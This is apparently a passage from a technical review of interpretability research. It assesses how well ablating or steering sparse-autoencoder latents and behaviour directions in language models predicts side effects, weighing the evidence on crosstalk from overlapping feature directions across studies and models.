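Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, looked for latents that affect a model's calibration, meaning how well its confidence matches how often it is right. They ablated, one at a time, 300 latents that were often active and whose activity correlated with correct answers. The average gap between confidence and accuracy changed by 0.0125 percentage points, and for half of the latents the change was between −0.005 and 0.028 points. These typical changes are too small to matter in practice, since one of the models they studied, DeepSeek-7B-Chat, had a gap of about 22 points.

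Steering with groups of the most influential latents didn't help either, although small effects could in principle add up (300 times 0.0125 is 3.75 points). With the top 128, accuracy fell by 0.12 points and the gap grew by 0.14 points. A separate network trained to predict correctness from the activations improved calibration considerably, and Miao, Cho and Ungar conclude that the signal is spread over many units. But their network corrects the answer probabilities directly and leaves the model's activations unchanged. Its success shows that the activations contain information about correctness, but the model may not use that information, in which case ablating it should change nothing.

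*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studies how Gemma-3-4B-IT represents its role as an assistant and the characters it plays. In a preliminary check, the researchers also found that ablating a single latent rarely changed the behaviour it was clearly tied to, so they steered in both directions instead. They explain that an SAE may split one feature among several latents, and that the model can recover information removed at one token from other tokens that also carry it.

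Splitting a feature across several latents can hide the effect of ablating one of them. Suppose four latents each contribute 0.25 to a readout, and the behaviour appears whenever the total exceeds 0.5. Ablating one latent leaves 0.75, so the behaviour is unchanged. If all four instead contribute nothing, raising one latent's contribution to 0.6 produces the behaviour. The same latent would therefore seem to have no influence when ablated but to control the behaviour when steered.

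Redundancy can protect unrelated behaviours in the same way. If a small leak reduces another feature's readout from 1 to 0.95, later layers may still detect that feature. Features may therefore overlap even if an ablation has no measurable side effects, especially if it didn't affect its target either. The result is more informative if the experimenter first removes enough latents to make the target behaviour disappear, and then measures other behaviours. Comparing the raw damage from ablation and steering can mislead, because in a linear system a latent ablation with a tenth of steering's intended effect should also have about a tenth of its leak.

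Removing a single latent can have visible effects when there is less redundancy. Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Features Emerge as Discrete States*, applied an SAE to Dora-VAE, a model that compresses and reconstructs 3D shapes. The model represents each object as 4,096 vectors of 64 numbers, and about 8 of the SAE's 512 latents are active on each vector. Removing one latent made parts of some objects vanish and reappear elsewhere. Each ablation removed the latent from all of an object's vectors, so the model couldn't recover the information from the same latent at another position. Because so few latents are active, each one also tends to account for a large share of a vector.

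The experimenters ran 848,000 ablations on 53,000 objects, removing each latent in steps of 5 percent. The reconstruction error often stayed low at first, rose steeply over a short range and then levelled off. The steepest point was usually near the middle for latents with large effects, but tended to fall on either side of it for latents with small effects. The experimenters suggest that the model shifts the values of less important features to limit interference from superposition. This is plausible, but they infer it from the pattern of errors. Having 512 latents in 64 dimensions doesn't establish superposition either, because the experimenters chose the size of the dictionary. A more direct test would be to check whether the steepest point moves further from the middle for latents whose directions overlap more with others active on the same object.

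## Do features with overlapping directions move together?

Most of the steering and ablation studies described so far measured what changed without checking whether the directions overlapped. Two studies of single latents measure overlap first and then steer. *Signal in the Noise* pushes along one latent and measures whether the output shifts towards another latent whose direction overlaps with it. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, pushes along one latent and counts how many latents change in a later layer. Overlap predicts side effects in both studies, though not in every model. It is less certain that the overlapping latents represent unrelated features, or even separate ones.

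### Steering one latent towards another

*Signal in the Noise* used two small models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2-small, with published SAEs of 32,768 latents for each main part of every layer. It sampled 180 target latents in Pythia-70M and 480 in GPT-2-small, and paired each with about 15 other latents, whose decoder directions overlapped with the target's by 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2, 0.2 to 0.3, 0.3 to 0.4, or more than 0.4. It then steered with the other latents and measured the effect on the target.

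The pairs had to be unrelated in meaning. GPT-4o-mini wrote a short description of each latent, and an embedding model turned the descriptions into vectors. The researchers grouped latents with similar descriptions and took the steered latent from a different group than the target. They repeated this with similarity cutoffs of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15. In one layer of Pythia-70M, about 90 percent of all pairs have a similarity below 0.40, so the loosest cutoff excludes very little. Only 14 percent fall below 0.15, so results at the strictest cutoff are the most convincing.

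To measure the effect, the researchers had another language model write three incomplete sentences for each target, all calling for the token that activates it most. Let $T$ be the set of tokens that activate the target to at least 80 percent of its maximum, $p(t)$ the probability of token $t$ as the next word, and $E_t$ the token's embedding, the vector that represents it in the model. The score is

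$$c = \sum_t p(t)\,\max_{s \in T} \cos(E_t, E_s)$$

The value of $c$ is high if the probable next tokens have embeddings close to those of the target's tokens. The effect of steering is the relative change in $c$. The researchers tried strengths from −20 to 20 and kept the best result for each sentence.

At all four cutoffs, steering with the overlapping latents raised the score more than steering with random latents did, and the effect was larger at higher overlaps. This also held in two regressions. Both controlled for the similarity of the descriptions and the type of layer, and one also controlled for the score before steering. When the researchers replaced the descriptions in one layer of Pythia-70M with new ones from a different language model, strongly overlapping latents still had far more effect than random ones.

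The effect in GPT-2-small was about a hundredth the size of that in Pythia-70M. Part of the gap came from targets that barely responded even to a push along their own direction. Excluding them raised the average effect fivefold in Pythia-70M and a hundredfold in GPT-2-small, narrowing the gap to about tenfold. In a smaller test on Gemma-2-2B, the size of the effect was between those in the other two models.

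If the push were just too strong, the side effects would not follow overlap, so these results are good evidence against that explanation. They are less informative about the formula for crosstalk. Under that formula, with an overlap of 0.4, a push of 10 along the steered latent would affect the target as much as a push of 4 along the target's own direction. Because the researchers chose the best strength separately for each sentence, their averages can't show whether the effect grows in proportion to overlap. The search also included negative strengths, so it doesn't test whether reversing the push reverses the side effect.

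The overlaps are also much larger than chance would produce. Pythia-70M has 512 dimensions, so two random directions typically overlap by 0.044, and at most about 2 percent of random pairs would exceed 0.1. In the layer mentioned above, 14.5 percent of latent pairs exceeded 0.1. An overlap of 0.4 is nine times the typical random value. Something must therefore have brought the directions of the most effective pairs together, because a model that spread its features evenly would have only small overlaps.

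The same researchers scaled the activity of single neurons by factors from 0 to 20. Neurons connected to more groups of latents generally had more influence on the output. Amplifying neurons connected to more than 500 groups had a very large effect, but silencing them had less effect than silencing neurons with fewer connections. This resembles the predicted difference between steering and ablation, but the two changes differed greatly in size, since multiplying a neuron's activity by 20 changes it 19 times as much as setting it to zero.

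### What the score picks up

The published examples show that a rising score can mean several things. The table gives changes in probability in percentage points. The first two rows come from steering with latents, and the last comes from a gradient-based method described below.

| Model | Steered towards | Target | Sentence | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | Specific surnames | Geographical locations | "In the next week, we will go to" | Berlin 2.5, London 1.2, To 1.0 | our 2.9, some 1.2, an 1.0 |
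| GPT-2-small | Positive or negative outcomes | Expressions of sadness | "After hearing the bad news, she felt incredibly" | grateful 5.1, blessed 2.8, excited 2.8 | bad 4.7, guilty 4.4, uncomfortable 2.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | The verb "be" | Locations | "She always dreamed of owning a small cafe in" | Vienna 8.0, Munich 7.1, Berlin 3.8 | France 0.8, town 0.7, Italy 0.6 |

In the first example, Berlin and London are surnames as well as cities, so steering towards surnames may have worked as intended. In the second, steering made the sentence less sad but could still raise the score, because words for opposite emotions occur in similar contexts and tend to have similar embeddings. The two latents are also related, since bad outcomes make people sad.

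The sentences also make the target likely. A place name is one of the few natural continuations of "we will go to", so anything that lowers the probability of words such as "our" and "some" leaves more probability for place names. Steering with random latents should cause some of this shift too, so the shift doesn't explain why the effect rises with overlap. But it means a higher score doesn't necessarily come from activating the target feature.

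The researchers also report the total probability of the target's own tokens, which avoids the problem with embeddings. On this measure, the most strongly overlapping latents had similar effects in all three models, raising the probability about a hundredfold. Such an increase can be misleading when the starting probability is tiny. A rise from 0.001 to 0.1 percent, for example, would rarely change the generated text.

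Both measures are taken at the model's output, which makes them better evidence than a change in projection at the steered layer. However, the residual stream carries the steered direction all the way to the output, so two latents with overlapping directions will promote some of the same tokens even if no layer in between responds to either of them. The experiments show that overlap affects the model's next-token predictions, but not that later layers respond to one feature as if it were the other.

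### Relations that the descriptions miss

Short descriptions of two latents can easily leave out what they have in common, such as a piece of text. One overlapping pair consists of a latent for playing cards and one for economic researchers, one of whom is named Card. Another consists of a latent for the letters "acher" and one for researchers on the minimum wage, whose names include Wascher.

To find out how common such links are, the researchers collected 459,229 pairs that occur in similar form in both small models, with an overlap above 0.4 and a description similarity below 0.2. They used two language models to classify each pair as related in any way or unrelated. One model classified 9.5 percent of the pairs as related and the other 26.8 percent, and at least one of them did so for 27.7 percent. These percentages don't show whether pairs with more overlap are more likely to be related,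 because the researchers didn't run the same test on pairs with low overlap.

In a second test, the researchers matched each of 3,800 strongly overlapping pairs with another pair whose descriptions were about equally similar but whose overlap was below 0.1. GPT-5-mini then judged which pair was more closely related and chose the strongly overlapping one 64.3 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. If the judge always recognised a real relation and otherwise guessed, about 29 percent of the strongly overlapping pairs would have to be related, since it would choose half of the remaining 71 percent by chance. That is close to the 27.7 percent from the first test.

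So the control for meaning leaves a substantial minority of related pairs in the data, which might account for much of the steering effect or very little of it. Repeating the steering experiment with only the pairs that both judges called unrelated would give a better estimate, though it would still include some related pairs. For example, both judges rejected a link between a latent for "Beethoven" and one for frustration, but the researchers suggest that texts about the composer's deafness may connect them.

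### Gradient directions and larger models

In a further experiment, the researchers steered with gradients instead of decoder directions. For each latent, they computed the gradient at the token that activates the latent most. The main text describes it as a gradient with respect to the layer's neurons, but the appendix defines it with respect to the token's embedding, so the exact procedure is uncertain.

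Steering with these gradients had about ten times as much effect, but the effect now hardly depended on overlap. The target's own gradient worked less well than the gradients of the supposedly unrelated latents. If the output changed because the push also affected the target, pushing towards the target itself should have worked best. The researchers suggest that gradients aren't tied to the overlaps in the SAE, and that the SAE's latents are somewhat arbitrary. The result also fits the concern about the sentences, since a strong disturbance in any direction could favour the expected kind of word. Under either explanation, the larger effects are not evidence of crosstalk between overlapping latents.

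The researchers then looked for the same effects in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They took tokens that activate the relevant latents in both small models and computed new gradients for them in the larger models. After they tuned the steering strength, relevant words appeared notably more often among the ten most probable next tokens in over 95 percent of cases for places, names and emotions. This success rate is hard to interpret without comparing it with random vectors. The researchers also thought that steering at these strengths had probably impaired the model substantially. At a quarter of the strength, 149 of 174 vectors for places still lowered Llama's accuracy on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a text.

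From the shared pairs and the larger models, the researchers conclude that overlap follows a stable organisation that different models converge on, and is not an accident of training. They also conclude that people can't readily interpret much of this organisation.

If they are right, much of the effect is not crosstalk between arbitrarily packed features. In the retrained toy classifiers, the overlaps that recurred mostly came from correlations in the data. A pair that overlaps in both Pythia-70M and GPT-2-small is therefore more likely to reflect something in the text, such as a shared spelling or two topics that often occur together, as with "December" and "Christmas" in the toy networks. But some matches would arise by chance, because each SAE has tens of thousands of latents and many descriptions are vague. Shuffling which latents overlap in one of the models would show how many shared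 pairs to expect by chance.

### Crowded latents and the spread of changes

Duan asks whether the side effects of steering a latent can be predicted before anyone steers it. One of the predictors is decoder crowding, which measures how close a latent's direction is to its nearest neighbours in the dictionary. If $N_K(i)$ contains the $K$ latents whose directions overlap most with that of latent $i$, regardless of sign, then

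$$\text{crowding}_i = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{j \in N_K(i)} |\cos(d_i, d_j)|$$

Khan and colleagues used similar measures to predict how strong the steering had to be to increase refusals. Duan instead looked at how many other latents changed.

For each of four models, Duan selected 300 latents and added each one's decoder direction once, at the last token of a 48-token text from Wikipedia. The texts included some that strongly activate the latent, some chosen at random and some in which the latent is weak or silent. A second SAE, one to four layers later, then showed which latents had changed. There were two main outcomes:

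- Stability is the average cosine similarity between the change in the output scores on each text and the mean change over all texts. It is high if steering has the same effect everywhere.
- Spread is the average number of later latents, from a fixed set of frequently active ones, whose activity changes by more than 0.05.

The push was weak enough to leave the next-token probabilities almost unchanged, so excessive strength is an unlikely cause of the spread. In GPT-2-small, more crowded latents changed more of the later latents, with a rank correlation of 0.466. In the other models, crowding was not the best single predictor of spread. The table shows how well groups of predictors, fitted to some latents, ranked other latents by spread. "Geometry" includes crowding, the lengths of the encoder and decoder vectors, and the angle between them. "Direct output" describes what the decoder direction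 would add to each token's score if no later layer responded to it. The last column combines all the predictors except activation strength.

| Model | Crowding | Geometry | Direct output | Activation strength | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Pythia-70M | −0.05 | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.17 | 0.33 | −0.04 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
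| Llama-3.1-8B | – | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.63 |

The result for Pythia-70M is surprising because *Signal in the Noise* found that overlap had much larger effects in this model than in GPT-2-small, yet here crowding doesn't help predict spread. The two findings don't strictly conflict, because the first concerns overlap between two particular latents and the second concerns the total number of changes. The choice of layer may also matter. Duan's second SAE for Pythia-70M reads the model's final layer, where latents probably relate to the next token. That would explain why a latent's direct effect on the output predicts spread so well there.

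In Llama-3.1-8B, the geometric signal partly reflects steering strength. The SAE's decoder vectors differ in length, and Duan added each one at its original length, so latents with longer vectors were steered more strongly. Vector length had a rank correlation of 0.727 with the size of the effect on the output and 0.414 with spread. In the other three SAEs, all decoder vectors have the same length.

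Spread is also a broad measure of side effects, because it includes the normal effects of a feature. If a latent for dogs activates later latents for pets and barking, each adds to the count. Duan doesn't separate related from unrelated latents, or check whether the latents that change most have directions close to the steered latent's. Crosstalk would produce a correlation between crowding and spread, but the correlation would also appear if crowded latents belong to topics on which the model has many related features.

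### Choosing latents in advance

Duan also tested whether the predictions help choose latents. A regression fitted to one set of latents ranked unseen ones by predicted stability and spread. Duan then steered the latents with the best and worst predictions on new texts. Each group had 25 to 32 latents. The table shows spread divided by the size of the effect on the output. Lower is better for this measure, and higher is better for stability.

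| Model | Stability, best group | Stability, worst group | Spread, best group | Spread, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.433 | 0.450 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 32,000 latents | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.209 | 0.281 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 128,000 latents | 0.260 | 0.222 | 0.248 | 0.293 |

The predictions for GPT-2-small used only geometry. The best group was clearly more stable and had 13 percent less spread, but the difference in spread was not significant after the stricter of two corrections for multiple tests, or at twice the steering strength. In Pythia-70M only stability improved. Spread fell by only 4 percent in Gemma-2-2B, and by 26 percent in Llama-3.1-8B with the smaller dictionary. Duan concludes that side effects are predictable, but that no single property of a latent, including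 crowding, predicts them across models.

For the last row, Duan checked the effect of the dictionary by replacing the Llama SAEs with versions four times as large, leaving the model, layers and texts unchanged. The predictors still worked, but their average advantage over activation strength alone fell from 0.386 to 0.266. The differences between the best and worst groups were no longer significant for either outcome. The loss of significance could be chance, since each group had 25 latents and the differences still point in the expected direction.

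### Does crowding describe the model or the dictionary?

Crowding depends on the SAE as well as on how tightly the model packs its features, often for reasons unrelated to the number of dimensions, which makes it weaker evidence about superposition. When a larger dictionary splits one San Francisco latent into eleven, the new latents will probably be crowded because their directions are similar, although the model has not changed. If the later SAE splits the same feature too, steering one of these latents may activate several later latents that all represent that feature. Spread would then rise with crowding even if steering affected no other feature.

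Average crowding was higher than chance overlap would typically produce. In Gemma-2-2B, it was 0.184 for the latents that Duan tested, while the nearest neighbour among the same number of random directions would typically overlap by only about 0.08. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096 dimensions, the average was 0.258, while the nearest of 32,000 random directions would overlap by about 0.07. This suggests that such close neighbours are more likely to be related features, or fragments of the same feature, than directions that overlap by chance.

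Crowding also doesn't fall steadily as models get wider. It was 0.369 in Pythia-70M, with 512 dimensions, and 0.390 in GPT-2-small, with 768. Llama-3.1-8B is wider than Gemma-2-2B but had more crowded latents. The comparison is rough because the SAEs also differ in type and size. GPT-2-small and Pythia-70M share one type of SAE, while Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B each have another, so how the SAEs were trained could account for much of the variation.

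Under Shi and colleagues' definition, superposition requires both overlapping directions and a single decoder that can recover each feature's value to within a stated error. Neither steering study can test the decoder requirement, because both use the latents as their list of features and have no independent record of the features' true values.

Training several SAEs on the same layer from different random seeds would help show whether the geometry comes from the model or the dictionary. If steering along matching latents disturbed the same features in each SAE, and disturbed them more when they overlapped more with the steered latent, the geometry would more plausibly come from the model. Before counting the changes, researchers could also merge latents that always activate on the same texts, which would reduce the effect of feature splitting. Duan's comparison of two dictionary sizes partly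 tests whether the results depend on the dictionary, but it doesn't match individual latents between the two.

### Overlap during fine-tuning

Minegishi and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning on a narrow task sometimes makes a model misbehave in largely unrelated situations. Training that strengthens some features may also strengthen harmful features that overlap with them. A filter based on this idea cut misaligned outputs from 87 to 57.

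The filter may be useful whatever the reason for the overlap, but its success is weak evidence of crosstalk. Training examples whose features lie close to harmful ones may also be harmful in content, so removing them would help even if the overlap had no effect. Comparisons between the steering directions of whole behaviours have the same problem. Fine-tuning adds another because it changes the model's weights, so the layers that use a feature can change along with the feature. A more direct test would keep the training examples the same and reduce only the overlap between the two sets of features.

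## Do behaviours with similar steering directions move together?

Researchers can test overlap on a larger scale with steering directions for whole behaviours, such as being concise or admitting uncertainty. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) estimated directions for 67 behaviours in three models and measured how steering one behaviour affected the others. Side effects were common, but the similarity between two directions was a poor predictor of them. In some pairs, steering the first behaviour strengthened the second, while steering the second weakened the first. These results rule out a simple version of the overlap hypothesis, in which similarity alone determines side effects, but leave other versions open.

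### Measuring one side effect

The 67 behaviours range from using analogies to refusing borderline requests, and the models were Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each behaviour, Ong and colleagues computed a difference-of-means direction from about 50 pairs of prompts. To find out how steering towards thoroughness affects the disclosure of uncertainty, for example, they took these steps:

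1. They found the widest range of steering strengths, from negative to positive, at which the model still wrote coherent text.
2. At five evenly spaced strengths in this range, the model answered each of 96 prompts four times. The prompts covered six situations, including coding, emotional support and borderline-harmful requests.
3. Another language model, Gemma-4-31B, rated how much uncertainty each answer disclosed, on a scale from 1 to 4.
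4. For each prompt, they fitted a straight line to the 20 ratings and took its slope.
5. They averaged the 96 slopes.

If $s$ is the rating of an answer at steering strength $\alpha$, and $\bar\alpha$ is the average strength, the slope for prompt $p$ is

$$\hat\beta_p = \frac{\sum (\alpha - \bar\alpha)\, s}{\sum (\alpha - \bar\alpha)^2}$$

with both sums running over the 20 answers. The average slope $M$ is one entry of the cross-effect matrix, which has a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. Multiplying $M$ by the width of the range gives the change in rating from one end of the range to the other. To test whether an entry differs from zero, Ong and colleagues computed

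$$t = \frac{M}{\hat\sigma / \sqrt{96}}$$

where $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the slopes across prompts. They then corrected for the thousands of entries tested, so that no more than about 5 percent of the significant ones should be false positives. The whole matrix took about 128,000 generations per model. Steering reliably changed the intended behaviour for 52, 52 and 47 of the 67 behaviours in the three models, and only these counted as steered behaviours.

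The measurements are repeatable. Matrices from two separate halves of the prompts had rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.86, and a second judge from another model family agreed closely with the first. The judge's agreement with people is less certain. One researcher rated examples of 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, and agreement met the standard set in advance for only four.

### One broad pattern

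Between 33 and 50 percent of the pairs showed a significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, roughly twice the smallest effect the experiment could detect. In Gemma-3-4B, the largest was 1.09 points: steering the model to explain its policies more clearly also made it volunteer more suggestions.

A single pattern accounts for about 64 percent of the variance in each matrix. It runs from terse answers to answers with examples, background and suggested next steps. A standard measure of effective dimension, which estimates the number of patterns of comparable size, gives about five for each matrix and between 23 and 26 when the entries are shuffled at random.

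This counts against diffuse leakage, in which steering slightly disturbs many unrelated features. If chance overlaps determined the side effects, each pair would behave more or less independently and the matrix would look more like the shuffled one. Diffuse leakage should also occur when steering along random directions, but in a small check these moved the ratings by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. The check covered only six entries with one random seed, so it would not be convincing on its own.

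Neither result rules out an impurity that many of the steering directions share. Prompts that call for analogies, examples or thoroughness probably all call for longer answers. If so, subtracting the averages leaves some "elaborate more" in every direction, and steering along any of them would produce the main pattern even if all the model's features were perpendicular. The more strongly a steered behaviour followed the pattern, the more it tended to change the length of the answers, with a correlation of at least 0.93. The pattern remained after Ong and colleagues adjusted the ratings for the judge's response to length, so that response doesn't explain it. The 67 rating scales also don't all measure the same thing, since the largest pattern in the ratings of unsteered answers explained no more than 10 percent of their variance.

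Roughly half of the significant side effects depend mostly on something other than the main pattern, which makes them better candidates for crosstalk. One prediction was that crosstalk would be worst between features that normally exclude each other. The data allow a rough check of this, using pairs of behaviours that almost never received high ratings in the same unsteered answer. These made up 12 to 18 percent of the pairs tested, depending on the model, and 12 to 17 percent of the significant side effects, so mutually exclusive behaviours did not affect each other more often than others did. However, each behaviour probably involves many features, and two behaviours can exclude each other without all of their features doing so.

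### How much similarity predicts

Ong and colleagues compared the steering directions by cosine similarity and by several variants of it, including whitened cosine. Ordinary activations vary much more along some directions than along others. If two steering directions both lean towards one of the highly variable directions, their cosine is high even if they differ in every other respect. Whitening first rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions:

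$$\cos\!\left(\Sigma^{-1/2} v_i,\; \Sigma^{-1/2} v_j\right)$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations on unsteered text, adjusted slightly so that directions with almost no variation don't dominate. The vectors $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$, for example, have a cosine of 0.8. If the activations' standard deviation is nine times as large along the first axis as along the second, whitening turns these vectors into $(1/3, 1)$ and $(1/3, -1)$, whose cosine is −0.8.

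To test each measure, the researchers left out one behaviour at a time, fitted a line relating similarity to side effects among the rest, and used the line to predict the side effects involving the omitted one.

| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a significant side effect | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Variance explained by cosine | 6.1% | 0.9% | 19.4% |
| Variance explained by the best measure | 21.5% | 23.2% | 19.4% |
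| Pairs that affect each other with opposite signs | 39 | 95 | 53 |

Whitened cosine was the best measure for the two Gemma models, and plain cosine was the best for Qwen. The figures for the best measure are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers could choose it only after seeing the side effects.

A component shared by the steering directions may account for much of this limited success. When the researchers removed the largest shared component, the best measure explained at most 3.2 percent of the variance in any model. But in Gemma-3-12B, removing the same kind of component before computing plain cosine raised the variance explained from 0.9 to 23.1 percent, so in that model the shared component was also masking a relation between similarity and side effects.

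### Opposite effects in the two directions

Among the pairs in which each behaviour significantly affects the other, 18 to 26 percent have effects of opposite signs. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness makes the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty makes it less thorough. All 39 opposite-sign pairs in Gemma-3-4B passed a stricter test that required both effects to be significant in their observed directions, as did 89 of 90 in Gemma-3-12B and 46 of 53 in Qwen.

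Every version of cosine similarity is symmetric, so it can't predict that two behaviours will affect each other with opposite signs, even if some behaviours are easier to move than others. Opposite signs therefore refute the hypothesis that a single symmetric overlap between steering directions determines how two behaviours affect each other. They are still compatible with crosstalk in general, because separate read and write directions can produce opposite signs as well as one-way effects. In the earlier example with write directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, suppose later layers read the first feature along $(1, -1)$. A unit push on the first feature still raises the second by 0.6, but a unit push on the second lowers the first by 0.2.

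Asymmetry only partly explains why similarity predicts so little. The symmetric part of the matrix makes up 59 to 65 percent of the total squared effect, including the effects of behaviours on themselves. A perfect symmetric measure could explain nearly that much, but the best one available explained 23 percent.

Opposite effects can also arise without a steering vector. *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (Cho, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports them in models prompted for particular styles. The researchers collected 12 common style words from 127 papers on conversational agents and asked GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B to "be concise", "be expert" and so on. A judge model then compared each answer with one written without a style instruction. The table shows how often the styled answer won, where 50 percent means no effect.

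| Pair of styles | First requested, second judged | Second requested, first judged |
|---|---|---|
| Expert and efficient | 66.0% | 34.6% |
| Impartial and concise | 57.7% | 44.9% |
| Impartial and empathetic | 40.1% | 57.6% |

The paper reports this figure as 34.6 percent in one place and 37.8 percent in another, but both are well below half. Cho and colleagues suggest that an expert answer is naturally efficient, whereas a model told to be efficient leaves out the depth that makes an answer seem expert. This is a real relation between the styles, and a similar one could hold between thoroughness and uncertainty, so opposite signs are weak evidence for separate read and write directions.

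Their best-known result is that asking for concise answers makes a model seem less expert. This result also comes from prompts, although Ong and colleagues cite it as a side effect of steering. Concise answers won the comparison for expertise only 25.6 percent of the time, but they were also much shorter, and the judge may have mistaken length for expertise.

The study used steering only to try to repair a side effect of prompting. In Llama-3-8B, adding a steering vector for expertise when the prompt asked for concise answers raised the win rate for expertise from 28 to 66 percent but lowered the win rate for concision from 81 to 37 percent. Asking for both styles in the prompt instead gave 71 percent for expertise and 48 percent for concision. Since the styles conflict with or without steering, most of the conflict probably comes from the styles themselves and not from the geometry of the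 steering vector.

### Forecasting side effects from ordinary text

Ong and colleagues also tried a predictor that treats the two behaviours differently. From 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered answers per model, they learned a linear map $W$ that predicts activations a few layers after the steered layer from those at the steered layer. For each behaviour $j$, they also trained a linear probe $r_j$ that predicts the judge's rating from the later activations. The forecast for steering behaviour $i$ is

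$$\hat M_{ij} = r_j \cdot (W v_i)$$

The map converts the push along $v_i$ into a change at the later layer, and the probe $r_j$ measures how much of that change matches behaviour $j$. Because $v_i$ is used for steering and $r_j$ for measurement, the predicted effect of steering behaviour $i$ on behaviour $j$ can have the opposite sign from the predicted effect of steering $j$ on $i$.

The next table shows how well several methods ranked the side effects of steering a behaviour that the researchers had left out, measured by average rank correlation.

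| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Whitened cosine | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Forecast | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Probes applied to the measured change in activations | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Read directions fitted to measured side effects | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

Among the 10 percent of effects it predicted to be largest, the forecast had the right sign in 68, 78 and 71 percent of cases. Always guessing the more common sign would have been right 50 to 58 percent of the time. But plain cosine scored 66, 75 and 67 percent on its own largest predictions, and a direct comparison found no reliable difference between the two methods. The forecast's advantage is in ranking a behaviour's side effects. It is less useful for finding the largest ones, because their size depends mainly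 on which behaviour is measured, and some behaviours move no matter what the experimenter steers.

The fourth row shows that replacing the map's prediction with the actual change in activations would improve the forecast only in Gemma-3-12B, so the forecast's weakness lies mostly in the probes. For the fifth row, the researchers fitted a new read direction for each behaviour to the side effects of steering all but one of the behaviours, then applied it to the activations measured when steering the one left out. This forecast was much better, which suggests that the side effects largely follow a linear readout of the later activations, as the crosstalk formula assumes.

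These results don't show that the behaviours are unrelated. A probe trained on ordinary answers will also pick up whatever usually accompanies a behaviour. A read direction fitted to side effects will match them whether they come from crosstalk, an impure steering direction or a real relation between the behaviours. The matrix also contains only about five patterns, so a good fit is easier to achieve than one might expect with 67 behaviours.

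Researchers disagree about whether a direction's overlap with a refusal direction predicts that steering along it will weaken a model's safeguards. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between overlap and weakened safeguards in any of their models.

### Making personality directions perpendicular

If overlap between steering directions causes side effects, removing the overlap should reduce them. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, tried this with the "Big Five" personality traits of psychology in Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B. They steered each trait up and down, had GPT-4o-mini rate the answers to interview questions on a scale from 1 to 5, and took the difference between the two ratings. They compared the original directions with five adjusted sets. The strictest adjustment that doesn't depend on the order of the traits is symmetric orthonormalisation.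 If the rows of $D$ are the five directions, each of length one, it replaces them with

$$D' = (D D^{\top})^{-1/2} D$$

After this adjustment, the cosine between any two directions was below $10^{-8}$. The table gives the effect size for the steered trait and for the other trait that changed most, before and after the adjustment.

| Steered trait | Llama: steered trait | Llama: largest side effect | Ministral: steered trait | Ministral: largest side effect |
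|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 → 2.9 | 3.5 → 3.0 | 3.3 → 3.1 | 3.3 → 2.8 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 → 2.9 | 2.9 → 2.6 | 2.2 → 2.4 | 2.0 → 2.0 |
| Extraversion | 3.0 → 3.0 | 3.1 → 2.5 | 3.1 → 3.3 | 3.3 → 3.0 |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 → 3.7 | 2.8 → 3.1 | 2.7 → 2.8 | 3.3 → 2.3 |
| Neuroticism | 3.1 → 3.2 | 3.1 → 3.1 | 0.7 → 0.1 | 1.2 → 1.1 |

On average, the largest side effect fell by 7 percent in Llama and 15 percent in Ministral, while the intended effects hardly changed. The side effects also follow a common pattern. For example, steering Llama towards openness made it more agreeable, extraverted and conscientious, and less neurotic. Bhandari and colleagues describe this as movement along "a broader social axis", which resembles the single pattern of elaboration and terseness.

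The test removes only part of the overlap, because the adjustment makes the new directions perpendicular to one another but not to the original ones. The overlaps between new and original directions are the entries of $(D D^{\top})^{1/2}$. For two traits whose original directions overlap by 0.5, each new direction still overlaps with the other trait's original direction by 0.26. If a trait's expression depends on the activation along its original direction, the adjustment should only halve the side effect caused by overlap. A drop of 7 to 15 percent would then mean that overlap between these directions accounts for perhaps 15 to 30 percent of the side effects. This estimate is rough, because many of the effects are close to the maximum of 4 points, where weaker steering may not lower the rating much.

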